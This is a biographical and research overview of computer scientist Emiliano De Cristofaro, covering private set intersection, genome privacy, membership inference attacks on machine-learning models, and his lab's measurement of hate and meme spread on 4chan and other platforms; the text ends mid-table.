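# Emiliano De Cristofaro: career and research from UC Irvine to UCL and UC Riverside

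## Salerno, UC Irvine and PARC, 2000–2013

Emiliano De Cristofaro is an Italian computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Riverside. He became known for his work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people or organisations use data while limiting what they reveal about the individuals in it, and later for measuring hate and disinformation online. At University College London (UCL), which he joined in 2013, he developed attacks that test how much a machine-learning model reveals about the people in its training data.

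### Education and internships

De Cristofaro entered the University of Salerno, in southern Italy, in 2000 and graduated summa cum laude in computer science in 2005, after what was then a five-year degree. According to his CV (March 2026), he stayed on as a research assistant from January 2006 to August 2007, working with Carlo Blundo, Giuseppe Persiano and Vincenzo Auletta. Most of his papers from that time are about web services and Bluetooth. In a 2007 paper he wrote alone, he proposed a privacy-protecting way to combine readings from a network of sensors.

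He began a PhD in Networked Systems at the University of California, Irvine, in autumn 2007 and finished it in summer 2011. His adviser was Gene Tsudik, who works on security, privacy and applied cryptography (UC Irvine, *Gene Tsudik*). A four-year Dean's Fellowship paid for the doctorate, and in autumn 2010 he also held the only dissertation fellowship his department received.

He spent part of three of those years in European laboratories: NEC in Heidelberg (2008), INRIA in Grenoble (2009) and Nokia in Lausanne (2010), according to *Professor Emiliano De Cristofaro*, a profile by HDR UK, Britain's health-data research institute. At NEC he worked on sensor networks again. His stay with Claude Castelluccia at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, led to an attack on Google's search histories. At Nokia he built protocols for smartphones, which led to a paper and a patent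 on scheduling appointments without revealing one's calendar.

### Sharing only what the other side may know

De Cristofaro's doctoral research dealt with cases where one party wants information from another, who is willing, or legally bound, to hand over that information and nothing more. In *Sharing Sensitive Information with Privacy*, De Cristofaro (2011) gave the example of airline passenger lists. The US Department of Homeland Security needs to know whether anyone on a flight is on its secret watch lists. Airlines at the time sent it their full manifests, including credit card numbers, even though almost all the passengers were innocent. Ideally, the department would learn only about the listed passengers, and the airline would learn nothing about the list.

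Hashing the names before comparing them does not solve this. A public hash function turns any text into a fixed-length number, but names are guessable, so anyone who receives the numbers can hash a directory of likely names and look for matches. Cryptographers already had a general solution, secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties compute a function of their private inputs as if a trusted outsider had done it for them. Its classic form, Andrew Yao's garbled circuits, works for any function that can be written as a circuit of logic gates. De Cristofaro chose specialised protocols instead, because a protocol made for one task is often faster.

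The dissertation centres on private set intersection, a task in which a client and a server each hold a list. The client learns which items the lists share and nothing else about the server's list. The server learns only the length of the client's list.

### The blind-signature protocol, step by step

In 2010 De Cristofaro and Tsudik published *Practical Private Set Intersection Protocols with Linear Complexity*, which contains a protocol based on blind RSA signatures. In RSA the signer publishes a modulus N and an exponent e and keeps a second exponent d secret. Raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, modulo N, gives the original number. The signer signs a number x by computing x^d mod N, which only the holder of d can do. In a blind signature, the signer does this without seeing x. The client multiplies x by r^e for a random r, the signer signs the product, and the client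 divides the result by r to get x^d.

Suppose an airline (the server) has the passengers Anna, Bruno and Dario, and an agency (the client) is looking for Bruno and Carla. This example uses the toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, but a real modulus N has hundreds of digits.

1. The airline hashes its names to numbers, say 4 for Anna, 5 for Bruno and 25 for Dario. It signs them by raising each to the 7th power modulo 33, which gives 16, 14 and 31. It then runs a second hash function over each signature and sends the agency the resulting tags.
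2. The agency hashes Bruno to 5 and Carla to 8. It picks the random factors 2 and 13 and sends 5 × 2³ = 7 and 8 × 13³ = 20, both modulo 33.
3. The airline signs what it received and returns 7⁷ = 28 and 20⁷ = 26, again modulo 33.
4. The agency divides out its random factors: 28 / 2 = 14 and 26 / 13 = 2. These are the airline's signatures on Bruno and Carla. The agency applies the second hash to both and looks for them among the tags. The tag for 14 is there, so Bruno is on the flight. The tag for 2 is not.

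The airline saw only 7 and 20, and with a suitable random factor either number could have come from any name. The agency held tags for Anna and Dario but could not test a guess against them, because it would first need the airline's signature on the guess. If the airline had sent its signatures without the second hash, the agency could have cubed 16 and 31, using the public exponent 3, to recover the hashes 4 and 25, and then tried names until the hashes matched.

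"Linear complexity" means that the work grows in proportion to the lengths of the lists. For two lists of 10,000 items, comparing every item on one with every item on the other takes 100 million encrypted comparisons. The blind-signature protocol takes 20,000 secret-key operations, and the server can do half of them before any client connects. The client does little computation, which suits a phone. As De Cristofaro acknowledged, some earlier protocols were also linear in theory, but each of their basic steps took so much computation that they remained impractical. The blind-signature protocol improved on them by using faster steps and doing some of the work in advance.

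Researchers soon disputed the size of the gain over the general method. Huang, Evans and Katz (2012), in *Private Set Intersection*, found that well-designed garbled circuits beat the De Cristofaro–Tsudik protocol in many settings. For items that fit in 32 bits, their fastest circuit protocol outperformed it at every security level they tried, and by several orders of magnitude at high levels. These results made the case for specialised protocols weaker than it had looked in 2010, at least where the universe of possible items is small. De Cristofaro and Tsudik responded the same year with a technical note on the performance of such protocols.

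### What the protocol leaves exposed

The client learns the intersection, which may be the most sensitive information in either list. If the items are disease mutations, a match amounts to a diagnosis. To reveal less, De Cristofaro, Gasti and Tsudik built a variant in *Fast and Private Computation of Cardinality of Set Intersection and Union* that tells the client only how many items match, though a client with a single item can still tell from the count whether it matches. Many applications need only some function of the common items, so Pinkas, Schneider and colleagues took the idea further in *Efficient Circuit-based PSI with Linear Communication* with a circuit that feeds the matches into another computation.

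A client can also lie about its list, filling it with guesses or even every possible item to learn what is on the server's list, while the protocol works as designed. Capping the list's length helps little, because the client can return with other guesses. De Cristofaro's answer was authorised private set intersection, in which a trusted authority, such as a judge, signs each item in advance and unsigned items never match. The length of a list can also be secret, as with a terrorist watch list, and he designed a version that hides it with Giuseppe Ateniese and Tsudik.

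The 2010 protocol also assumes that both sides follow the rules and only try to learn what they can from the messages. In *Linear-Complexity Private Set Intersection Protocols Secure in Malicious Model*, De Cristofaro, Kim and Tsudik kept the linear complexity while protecting against parties that break the rules. A client can still choose a dishonest list, so an authority is still needed.

### Genomes: Countering GATTACA

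The most concrete use of the dissertation's methods was in genetics. *Countering GATTACA* (Baldi, Baronio and colleagues, 2011), named after the 1997 film about genetic discrimination, was based on the expectation that people would soon own digital copies of their full genomes. Removing the name from such a file does not protect its owner's privacy, because the genome itself identifies them. De Cristofaro, Tsudik, Paolo Gasti and two colleagues from Irvine's genomics institute therefore rebuilt three existing laboratory tests as private computations between two people, or between a patient and a company.

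Knowledge of biology made the private paternity test much more efficient. Any two human genomes agree in about 99.5% of their letters, and a parent and child agree in more. The obvious private test counts matching letters across all 3 billion positions, which Baldi and colleagues estimated would take about ten days and hundreds of gigabytes of traffic. Comparing only a well-chosen 1% of the genome reduced this to 67 minutes of preparation and 67 minutes of live computation for each party. They then copied the laboratory method, in which an enzyme cuts DNA wherever a certain pattern occurs, such as CTGCAG, and the laboratory compares the lengths of some 25 marked fragments. Software can make the same cuts in a digital genome, so the two parties only need to count how many of the 25 lengths agree. The result is positive if there are fewer than two mismatches, and laboratories put the test's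 accuracy at about 99.999%.

Comparing lengths also makes the test robust to misread letters. A single one would change a hash of the fragment's content and prevent a match, but it doesn't change the fragment's length. The client learns only the number of matches. If it learned the lengths themselves, it could later test the same person against somebody else.

In the second test, a drug company checks whether a patient carries the variants that make a drug suitable or dangerous. The company may regard its list of variants as a trade secret, and the patient does not want the company to read the rest of the genome. The authors used authorised intersection, in which a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration signs the list of positions the company may query. The third test tells a couple whether both carry a mutation for the same recessive disease. Two healthy carriers of beta-thalassaemia,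 a blood disorder, have a 25% chance of having a child with the severe form.

| Test | Positions or fragments compared | One-off preparation | Live computation, each party | Data from the genome's owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternity | 25 fragments | 74 seconds to cut the genome | 3.4 ms | 3.5 KB |
| HIV drug abacavir (*hla-b*) | 2 positions | 206 minutes | 0.82 ms | 4.14 GB |
| Leukaemia drug dosage (*tpmt*) | 6 positions | 206 minutes | 2.46 ms | 4.14 GB |
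| Roberts syndrome | 52 positions | 67 minutes | 7.26 ms | 4.14 GB |
| Beta-thalassaemia | 500 positions | 67 minutes | 70 ms | 4.14 GB |

The times come from one core of an ordinary Intel processor. On a Nokia N900 smartphone, the live part of the paternity test took about a third of a second, so that test was practical in 2011. The other tests were less practical than their millisecond times imply, because the genome's owner must first send more than four gigabytes, which takes close to an hour at ten megabits per second. The figures are also based on 1024-bit keys, which standards bodies have since retired, and longer keys require more computation per item. The size of the beta-thalassaemia list was assumed, because no reliable computer version of that test existed.

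A dishonest client is also a problem in the couples' test, because no authority signs the queries. One partner could add mutations for unrelated diseases and learn whether the other carries them. Baldi and colleagues left this as an open problem.

### The attack on Google's search histories

De Cristofaro also studied attacks during these years. In *Private Information Disclosure from Web Searches*, Castelluccia, De Cristofaro and Perito (2010) showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct much of a person's Google search history. Google stored this history in a service called Web History and often asked users to re-enter their password before they could view it. The search page had no such check and used an unencrypted connection. Each request carried a cookie, a small token that identifies a signed-in user, and anyone on the same open wireless network could copy the cookie.

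The attacker then used the cookie to exploit Google's search suggestions. When a signed-in user typed the start of a word, Google suggested completions, including up to three from the user's own past searches, which were visibly marked. The team's program, the Historiographer, sent the beginnings of words and collected the marked suggestions. Trying all 676 two-letter combinations and all 17,576 three-letter ones might have attracted notice, so the program started with the 121 most common two-letter openings in English. If one returned three marked suggestions, the user's history probably contained more matches, so the program added a third letter.

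Google suggested a past search only if the user had clicked on one of its results. The program recovered 65% of these searches on average, with about 440 requests per person, and about 81% with 2,000 requests. Measured against the full search history, the share was 34%. The sample was tiny. There were ten volunteers according to the text, but the results table has twelve rows, and the averages match the first ten. A simulation on the searches of 650,000 AOL users, released by AOL in 2006, gave a similar 64%, so the method did not depend on a few people's habits.

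To see how many people were exposed, Castelluccia and colleagues recorded a week of traffic at a research centre and at an exit node of Tor, the anonymity network. Between a third and a half of the Google users were signed in, and about half of those had Web History switched on. The team used cookies captured at the Tor node to open other Google services in 872 accounts. It retrieved the address book from 87% of them, past map searches from 79% and the owner's name from 75%. Unlike the volunteers, these people had not offered their accounts for study. The team said its software kept only aggregate counts and discarded the rest at once.

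The researchers reported the flaw to Google on 23 February 2010. Google temporarily suspended suggestions based on search history and moved the Web History page to encrypted connections. By April it had fixed most of the vulnerabilities, according to MIT Technology Review's *Peeking Into Users' Web History* (2010). The attack used these suggestions to infer a user's search history piece by piece, without access to the protected record itself. De Cristofaro's later attacks on trained models follow the same pattern.

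### PARC, 2011–2013

In September 2011 De Cristofaro joined PARC, the Xerox research company in Palo Alto, as a member of the research staff. His projects covered private data analysis, genomics and health care, new internet architectures and the usability of company security. He also led PARC's part in an electricity-sector cybersecurity programme funded by the US Department of Energy.

The work closest to his doctorate was on threat data. Companies log the internet addresses that probe or attack their networks, and can use these logs to forecast which addresses to block next, which is called predictive blacklisting. They could block more attackers if they pooled their logs, because an address that attacks one firm today may attack another tomorrow. Few want to, because logs also reveal a firm's weaknesses to rivals and courts. Private set intersection lets two firms find out how many attackers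 they have in common before either opens its logs to the other. His entry in dblp, the main computer science bibliography, lists the resulting paper with Julien Freudiger and Alejandro Brito, *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, which came out in 2015, after he had left.

Three patent filings divide the job in a similar way. One covers how a firm selects partners with whom sharing would be worthwhile, another covers how a central service can combine the firms' data without exposing it, and the third deals with trust in shared analysis. Freudiger, Brito, Ersin Uzun and Marshall Bern are co-inventors on all three. De Cristofaro's CV lists eight filings from the PARC work. Judging by their numbers, four are granted patents and four are published applications. The other five cover topics such as computing on people's locations without collecting them and checking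 whether an online dating profile is genuine.

PARC gave him its Excellence Award for his research in 2012, an honour that went to one person per group. He left in September 2013 and started at UCL the following month.

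## UCL, 2013–2023: posts, students and privacy in machine learning

### Posts and outside roles

De Cristofaro joined UCL in October 2013 as a senior lecturer, roughly an associate professor in American terms. He became a reader, one rank below full professor, in October 2017, and Professor of Security and Privacy Enhancing Technologies in October 2019. His profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, dates the professorship from 2018, but 2019 is almost certainly right. His CV gives the month of each promotion, and the HDR UK profile describes him as an associate professor and head of UCL's Information Security Research Group, a post he did not take up until September 2018.

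He led the group until August 2022. He directed UCL's master's degree in information security from 2015 to 2018, and taught cryptography and computer security on it. He also directed the university's Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research, a title the British government awards for strong research in the field, from January 2019 until he left in June 2023.

From October 2018 to September 2021 he was also a Faculty Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for research on data science and AI, where many researchers keep their university posts. De Cristofaro led its interest group on privacy in machine learning, which held a talk roughly every two weeks. In 2021 the speakers included Nicholas Carlini of Google, who spoke on extracting training data from large language models. After his fellowship ended, the seminars resumed in October 2021 under a new name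 and covered security as well as privacy, according to PriSec-ML's *Privacy and Security in ML Seminars*.

From May 2019 to May 2022 he sat on the Technology Advisory Panel of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The panel's terms of reference also list the philosopher Luciano Floridi as a member.

De Cristofaro was a co-principal investigator and member of the leadership team at REPHRAIN, a national research centre on privacy, harm reduction and adversarial influence online. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, gave the centre £6.9 million, of which UCL received about £800,000. REPHRAIN's remit covered both his privacy research and his studies of online communities. A later REPHRAIN profile gives his affiliation as Riverside but still lists his Turing and ICO roles as current, although both had ended by May 2022.

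### From building protections to testing them

In his first years at UCL, De Cristofaro continued to design ways to compute on private data. One of his main collaborators was George Danezis, a UCL professor who had worked on anonymous communication since 2000 and once headed the research group, according to Open Rights Group's *George Danezis*. In 2014 the two published a fast private test for genetic disease risk. In 2016, with the doctoral student Luca Melis, they published *Efficient Private Statistics with Succinct Sketches*, on gathering statistics from many people without seeing any one person's data.

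In June 2017 the Catalan data protection authority and the Parliament of Catalonia gave De Cristofaro their Data Protection by Design Award for work with Melis and Danezis. The CV does not name the work, but the 2016 paper is the only one it lists by just those three.

By then he was also attacking statistics and models that their owners thought safe to release. He mainly used membership inference attacks, which test whether a given person's record was in the data behind a model or published statistic. Presence alone can be sensitive, since someone whose data is in movement statistics about Alzheimer's patients presumably has Alzheimer's.

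The problem first appeared in genetics, where Nils Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that a disease study's published averages can reveal whether a person whose DNA is known took part. Reza Shokri and colleagues later attacked machine-learning classifiers, which tend to respond differently to examples from their training data. A company can use the same attack to check a model before releasing it, and a regulator can use it to find out whether someone trained a model on records they had no right to use.

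The standard defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what a computation releases. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means the output looks almost the same with or without the person, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker starts with even odds on whether someone is in the data. After seeing the output, the attacker can be at most 52% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% sure if it is 1 and 99.995% sure if it is 10. An ε of 10 guarantees almost no protection, although the noise may still stop a particular attack.

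Most differentially private methods add random noise. In the simplest one, the amount of noise depends on the most that one person's record could change the output, divided by ε.

### Location counts: "Knock Knock, Who's There?"

In *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017) tested whether an attacker could tell from a series of location counts if a particular person was among those counted. One such count might be "99 taxis in Union Square between 9 and 10 on Friday", which seems to reveal nothing about any one driver. Apostolos Pyrgelis was De Cristofaro's doctoral student. Carmela Troncoso, then at the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid, wrote several papers on location privacy with the two of them. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* won a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS, a leading security conference, in February 2018.

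The team used four weeks of journeys made in 2010 with the 10,000 busiest Oyster cards, London's travel passes, and three weeks of positions recorded in 2008 for 534 San Francisco taxis. For each hour, it counted the cards at each station and the taxis in each square of a city grid.

The attacker receives the counts for a group and must decide whether the target is in it. In the first version, the attacker knows the real movements of 1,100 of the London commuters, including the target, during the week in question, as a phone company might. The attacker assembles 400 practice groups from these people, 200 with the target and 200 without. The attacker then computes each group's counts, reduces them to seven summary figures per station, such as the mean and the maximum, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of group apart.

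Pyrgelis and colleagues scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random group that includes the target above one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Across 150 London targets, the best classifier averaged 0.99 for groups of 10 people, 0.94 for groups of 50 and 0.83 for groups of 100, but was close to guessing for groups of 1,000. Taxis were harder to detect than commuters because their trips depend on their passengers and follow no regular routine.

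A second attacker does not know anyone's movements but has seen three weeks of past counts for 150 groups and knows which groups included the target. If the publisher releases counts for the same groups in the fourth week, the attack reaches an AUC of 0.99 even when a group contains 9,500 of the 10,000 commuters. If the groups change, the AUC drops to 0.78 for groups of 100 and to roughly chance for groups of 1,000.

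The result for 9,500 people is the most striking in the paper, but it assumes the least plausible attacker. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) calls the assumption unrealistic because the attacker would need hundreds of labelled groups, and a publisher has no reason to reveal who is in each. The only plausible attacker of this kind is someone who computed the counts. The first attacker is more believable but already knows where the target went that week, and learns only that the target is in the group, which matters when the group itself is sensitive.

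The team then tested differential privacy against a worst-case attacker who already knew the true counts and whether the target was in the group. This attacker always succeeded when the counts had no added noise. The busiest London traveller appeared in 207 station-hours in a week, so the simplest method has to add noise on a scale of 207/ε to every hourly count, regardless of group size. At ε = 1, the counts were off by about 82 times their true value on average.

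A method designed for time series, which adds the noise to a compressed version of the data, did much better. At ε = 1, the average error was 70%, and the noise removed about 90% of the attacker's advantage over guessing. At ε = 10, the error was only 3%, but the noise removed just 45% of the advantage, or 20% when the attacker trained the classifier on noisy counts instead of clean ones. This is consistent with differential privacy, which guarantees very little at ε = 10, but accurate counts required a setting that weak.

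### Generative models: LOGAN

A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. Medical researchers were already using such models to make artificial images for study when *LOGAN* (2017), by Hayes, Melis, Danezis and De Cristofaro, presented the first membership inference attacks on them. The final version appeared in a privacy journal in 2019. Jamie Hayes was a doctoral student at UCL at the time and later moved to DeepMind.

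Generative models are harder to attack than classifiers because a classifier gives a confidence score for each input, which an attacker can compare between records, while a generator only outputs samples. LOGAN gets its score from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. If the discriminator has partly memorised the training images, it gives them higher probabilities than other real images.

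In the white-box attack, the attacker has stolen the model, including its discriminator. The attacker runs a pool of suspect images through the discriminator, ranks them by score and picks the top n, where n is the known size of the training set. In the black-box attack, the attacker can only draw samples from the model, so the attacker trains a new GAN on them and scores the suspect images with that GAN's discriminator. A stronger version also uses images that the attacker knows were or were not in the training set, up to 30% of each kind.

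| Attacker | Faces | Everyday objects | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Black-box, no other knowledge | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Black-box, some images known | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Each figure is the share of the attacker's picks that were correct in the best attack of that kind. The white-box scores are high partly because the models had trained for hundreds of rounds on small datasets and overfitted, learning particular examples as well as general patterns. One design, BEGAN, overfitted less, and the white-box attack on it scored only 19% on everyday objects. Developers also have little reason to release the discriminator, because the generator works without it.

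The black-box attack, the more realistic one, needed about 1.6 million samples, which Hayes and colleagues estimated would cost roughly $2,400. On the retina scans, the only medical data in the study, it did only slightly better than guessing unless the attacker already knew part of the training set.

Differential privacy could stop even the white-box attack. On faces, the attacker could do no better than guess against a differentially private GAN with ε = 1.5, though the attack was 85% accurate at ε = 28.3. But the generated faces were very poor when ε was below 10, the range the team considered acceptable.

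### Federated learning: unintended features

In federated learning, several parties, such as hospitals, train one model together without pooling their data. Each computes how its own records would change the model and shares only that update. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) showed what a dishonest participant can learn from the updates. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. Congzheng Song and co-author Vitaly Shmatikov were at Cornell.

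The membership attack is simple. A model that handles words or places stores a list of numbers for each one, and a training step changes only the lists for the words or places in the current batch of data. The attacker checks which lists changed. If they include the lists for every place a person visited, that person's record was probably in the batch. In a model trained on check-ins from the app Foursquare, with batches of 100 people, the attack missed no one, and 99% of the people it flagged were in the batch. With batches of 2,000, more lists changed at once, and the share of flagged people who were in the batch fell to 62%.

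The other attack infers properties of the data that are unrelated to the model's purpose. Suppose two parties are training a model to recognise gender from photographs, and one wants to know whether the other's photos show people with glasses. The attacker needs some labelled photos of their own. At each step, the attacker computes the updates that photos with glasses and photos without glasses would cause, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The attacker then applies this classifier to the other party's real updates. The AUC was 0.94 for ordinary glasses and 1 for sunglasses.

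The same method could identify a person. It detected photos of three of the five people tested with an AUC above 0.8, even when half the batch showed other people. It also revealed when someone first appeared in the data, which could expose a new relationship. An attacker can increase the leak without breaking the protocol by training their own copy of the model to recognise the property and sharing the resulting updates.

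More participants make the attack harder, because the attacker sees only their combined updates. On photographs, the AUC was around 0.8 with 12 participants and fell with more. Some Yelp reviewers were still recognisable among 30 participants by their unusual words. The attacker may also be unable to tell which participant the information came from. When participants shared averaged models instead of single updates, the attack found two of the four faces tested.

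Differential privacy helps less here than against the other attacks because its protection depends on what counts as one record. A guarantee for each photo limits membership inference on that photo. But if someone appears in 50 photos, a guarantee of ε = 1 per photo weakens to ε = 50 for all 50, so it does little to hide that the person is in the data. A guarantee for each participant's whole dataset would in theory limit every attack in the paper. Melis and colleagues tried this with up to 30 participants, but the noise was so large that the model never learned its task. They concluded that such methods need thousands of participants. This makes the methods better suited to a phone keyboard with millions of users than to a group of hospitals, where the attacks work best.

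Simpler defences did not solve the problem either. When participants shared only 10% of each update, the AUC for inferring where a text's author came from fell from 0.93 to 0.84. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the attack stronger.

### What changed afterwards

The attacks in the three studies targeted the small image, text and location models of their time, and the reported results are mostly averages, which can hide the people at greatest risk. Later researchers looked for those people. In April 2022, Florian Tramèr described to the PriSec-ML seminar an attack that identifies a small share of training examples with more than ten times the precision of earlier work.

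Differential privacy also now reduces accuracy less than it once did. That July, Soham De and Leonard Berrada of DeepMind told the seminar that they had reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the object images used in LOGAN, with ε = 8, up from the previous best of 71.7%. De Cristofaro moved on to privacy auditing, which measures how much a system leaks under attack and compares the result with the guaranteed limit. Hayes is again a co-author on a 2026 paper in the *Publications* list of SPA Lab, De Cristofaro's research group.

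### Doctoral students

De Cristofaro was the main adviser of eight people who have completed doctorates at UCL, and two more are still enrolled there. The dates and posts below come from SPA Lab's *The Team*, which is newer than his CV. The research areas are based on their papers with him listed in dblp and the CV.

| Student | At UCL | Research area | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca Melis | 2014–2018 | Private statistics, attacks on machine learning | Research scientist, Meta |
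| Lucky Onwuzurike | 2014–2018 | Android security and malware detection | Cybersecurity manager, World Association of Nuclear Operators |
| Apostolos Pyrgelis | 2015–2018 | Location privacy | Senior researcher, RISE Research Institutes of Sweden |
| Alexandros Mittos | 2016–2020 | Genome privacy, online debate about genetic testing | Head of AI Innovation Lab, Voly Group |
| Bristena Oprisanu | 2017–2021 | Privacy of genomic data | Forward deployed engineer, Google |
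| Antonis Papasavva | 2019–2024 | Fringe communities and the QAnon conspiracy theory | Cyber threat intelligence analyst, Guy Carpenter |
| Mohammad Naseri | 2019–2024 | Security and privacy of federated learning | Research scientist, Flower Labs |
| Alexandros Efstratiou | 2020–2024 | Misinformation and hostility between online groups | Postdoctoral researcher, University of Washington |
| Georgi Ganev | Since 2020 | Synthetic data | Still enrolled |
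| Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai | Since 2022 | Privacy auditing, browser tracking | Still enrolled |

Papasavva, Naseri and Efstratiou finished after De Cristofaro had moved to California. He still supervises Ganev and Annamalai, who have co-authored much of his privacy research at Riverside.

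## The iDRAMA Lab and the measurement of online harm, 2016–2023

While his students at UCL were attacking machine-learning models, De Cristofaro also began studying hate, harassment and disinformation on social media. He had already done some internet measurement. In 2014 he co-wrote a study that used bait pages to investigate fake Facebook likes, and another on web censorship in Syria, which was runner-up for best paper at IMC, a leading measurement conference.

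ENCASE, a European Union project to protect children on social networks, funded much of the new work. It ran from 2016 to 2019 with a budget of about €2.2 million, and De Cristofaro led UCL's part. According to CORDIS's *EnhaNcing seCurity And privacy in the Social wEb*, the EU's report on the project, the partners built a browser extension that warns a child of threats, a filter for the child's social media traffic, and software that learns to recognise bullies, sexual predators, fake accounts and hateful memes. They tried the system in Cypriot schools, and UCL used the research on fake accounts to start a company, Astroscreen.

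ENCASE also sent researchers to work at each other's institutions. GSI's *ENCASE*, a grant record, lists UCL, Cyprus University of Technology and the research arm of the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica among the partners. De Cristofaro's three main collaborators had each worked at one of these. Jeremy Blackburn, who wrote his doctoral thesis on cheating in online games, spent three years at Telefónica Research in Barcelona. Gianluca Stringhini, a security researcher, was a colleague at UCL before he moved to Boston University. Savvas Zannettou was at Cyprus University of Technology and now runs the CySafe Lab at TU Delft in the Netherlands.

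### The lab and its founders

The four became regular co-authors in the International Data-driven Research for Advanced Modeling and Analysis Lab, or iDRAMA Lab. Members call it a "meta-lab", an international group of researchers who work together from different institutions. In 2021 it had more than two dozen professors, doctoral students and industry researchers. By then they had studied nearly every large social platform except Facebook, where they no longer trusted the data they could collect. Zannettou ran its online seminars with De Cristofaro's student Antonis Papasavva.

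De Cristofaro's role in founding the lab is poorly documented. *Blackburn's quest*, a 2021 profile by Blackburn's present employer, Binghamton University, names Blackburn and Stringhini as co-founders but does not rule out others. The only source that names De Cristofaro as a founder is *Emiliano Cristofaro*, a listing on the executive-education website Coursalytics, which gives his role as "Founding Partner" from 2018. The listing reads like a copy of a profile he wrote himself, but the site gives no source. The lab's home page names no founders. De Cristofaro does not mention iDRAMA in his CV or on his homepage, where the only lab he says he started is SPA Lab, in 2023.

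His part in the research is much clearer. He co-authored at least 40 of the papers on the iDRAMA Lab's publication list, and in 2024 he was still publishing under its name, as a co-author of the iDRAMA-Scored-2024 dataset.

### 4chan's /pol/ and its raids

The group's first well-known study was of 4chan, an anonymous forum founded in 2003. A user starts a thread with an image and some text, others reply, and the site deletes the thread after a short time. 4chan's politics board, /pol/ ("Politically Incorrect"), has many far-right users and very light moderation.

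For *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues collected 8.3 million posts from 217,000 /pol/ threads between 30 June and 12 September 2016, during Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. They searched the posts for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced dictionary of more than 1,000 hateful words. These words appeared in 12% of posts on /pol/, 7.3% on 4chan's international board, 6.3% on its sports board and 2.2% of a sample of tweets. Counting words is crude because it includes ironic uses and misses hate expressed in ordinary language, but the gap between /pol/ and Twitter is wide. In 2017, the paper was runner-up for best paper at ICWSM, a conference on social media research.

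The more original part of the study was about raids, in which /pol/ users go to another site to disrupt its community. Typically someone posts a link to a YouTube video with the words "you know what to do". Open calls for raids break 4chan's rules, so the team had to look at timing rather than search for them.

Hine and colleagues estimated the lag between posts in 10,809 /pol/ threads and comments on the videos linked from them. For example, if people post in a thread at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:20, and comments appear under the video at 10:01, 10:06 and 10:21, the estimated lag is one minute, because that is the only one of the nine gaps between a post and a comment that occurs more than once. The study measured time as a fraction of each thread's life rather than in minutes. A lag near zero suggests that the same people are active in both places.

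The closer the lag was to zero, the more hateful comments the video tended to receive while the thread was live. Videos with closely synchronised comments also shared more commenters with other videos, as one would expect if the same accounts joined several raids. A news event could make people comment in both places at once, but that would not easily explain the recurring accounts. There is therefore good evidence that raids occurred, though Hine and colleagues did not claim they could tell whether any particular video had been raided. In 2019 De Cristofaro, Blackburn, Stringhini and others published a method for predicting which videos raiders would target.

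/pol/ users were less successful on Twitter. In September 2016 a thread proposed "Operation Google", a plan to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies to confuse Google's new anti-troll software. Within /pol/, use of the word "Google" rose to more than five times its normal rate and fell back within days. On Twitter, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of the 3 million tweets the team had for its busiest day, much less than press coverage had suggested.

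### Tracing memes across the web

Raids are a direct way for a small community to affect a larger one. In *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) asked whether small communities also affect larger ones indirectly, through the images they create. They used 160 million images posted between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, /pol/ and Gab, a social network with very little moderation. They treated The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum on Reddit, as a separate community. The paper won IMC's Distinguished Paper Award in 2018.

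The team first had to recognise a meme in its many versions:

1. **Hashing.** They gave each image a perceptual hash, a 64-bit fingerprint that changes only slightly when someone edits the picture. Two versions of a cartoon frog in a Nazi officer's cap, for example, have hashes that differ in 6 of the 64 bits.
2. **Clustering.** They compared all the images from /pol/, The_Donald and Gab with one another. An algorithm called DBSCAN formed a cluster wherever an image had enough others within 8 bits of it, and extended the cluster through their neighbours. Almost two-thirds of the images fitted no cluster, probably because most were one-off pictures and not memes.
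3. **Labelling.** They took the most typical image of each cluster and looked for matches in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes. This gave names to 12,600 of the 63,900 clusters. Three of the authors checked 200 labels and judged 89% of them correct.
4. **Matching.** They compared the images from all the communities, including Twitter and the rest of Reddit, with the labelled clusters and found 3.1 million postings of these memes.

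To estimate who influenced whom, they used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. They had applied it to news links the year before. For each cluster, the expected rate of new posts in community B at time t is

rate of B at t = background rate of B + the sum, over all earlier posts i, of w(i→B) × h(t − tᵢ).

The background rate covers posts that no earlier post in the data explains. The weight w is the number of extra posts in B that one post in i's community should cause on average, and h spreads that effect over time, usually with most of it soon after the post. Fitting the model finds the values that best account for the observed posting times.

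The team then divided the credit for each post among its possible causes. Suppose a meme appears on Twitter when the background contributes 1 to the rate and an earlier /pol/ post contributes 3. /pol/ gets 75% of the credit and Twitter gets 25%. If someone then posts the meme on Reddit, and the model attributes half of that post to the tweet, /pol/ gets 37.5% of the credit for the Reddit post. A community therefore also gets credit for memes that spread from it to a site through another community.

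| Community | Meme posts matched | Posts elsewhere credited to it, per 100 of its own |
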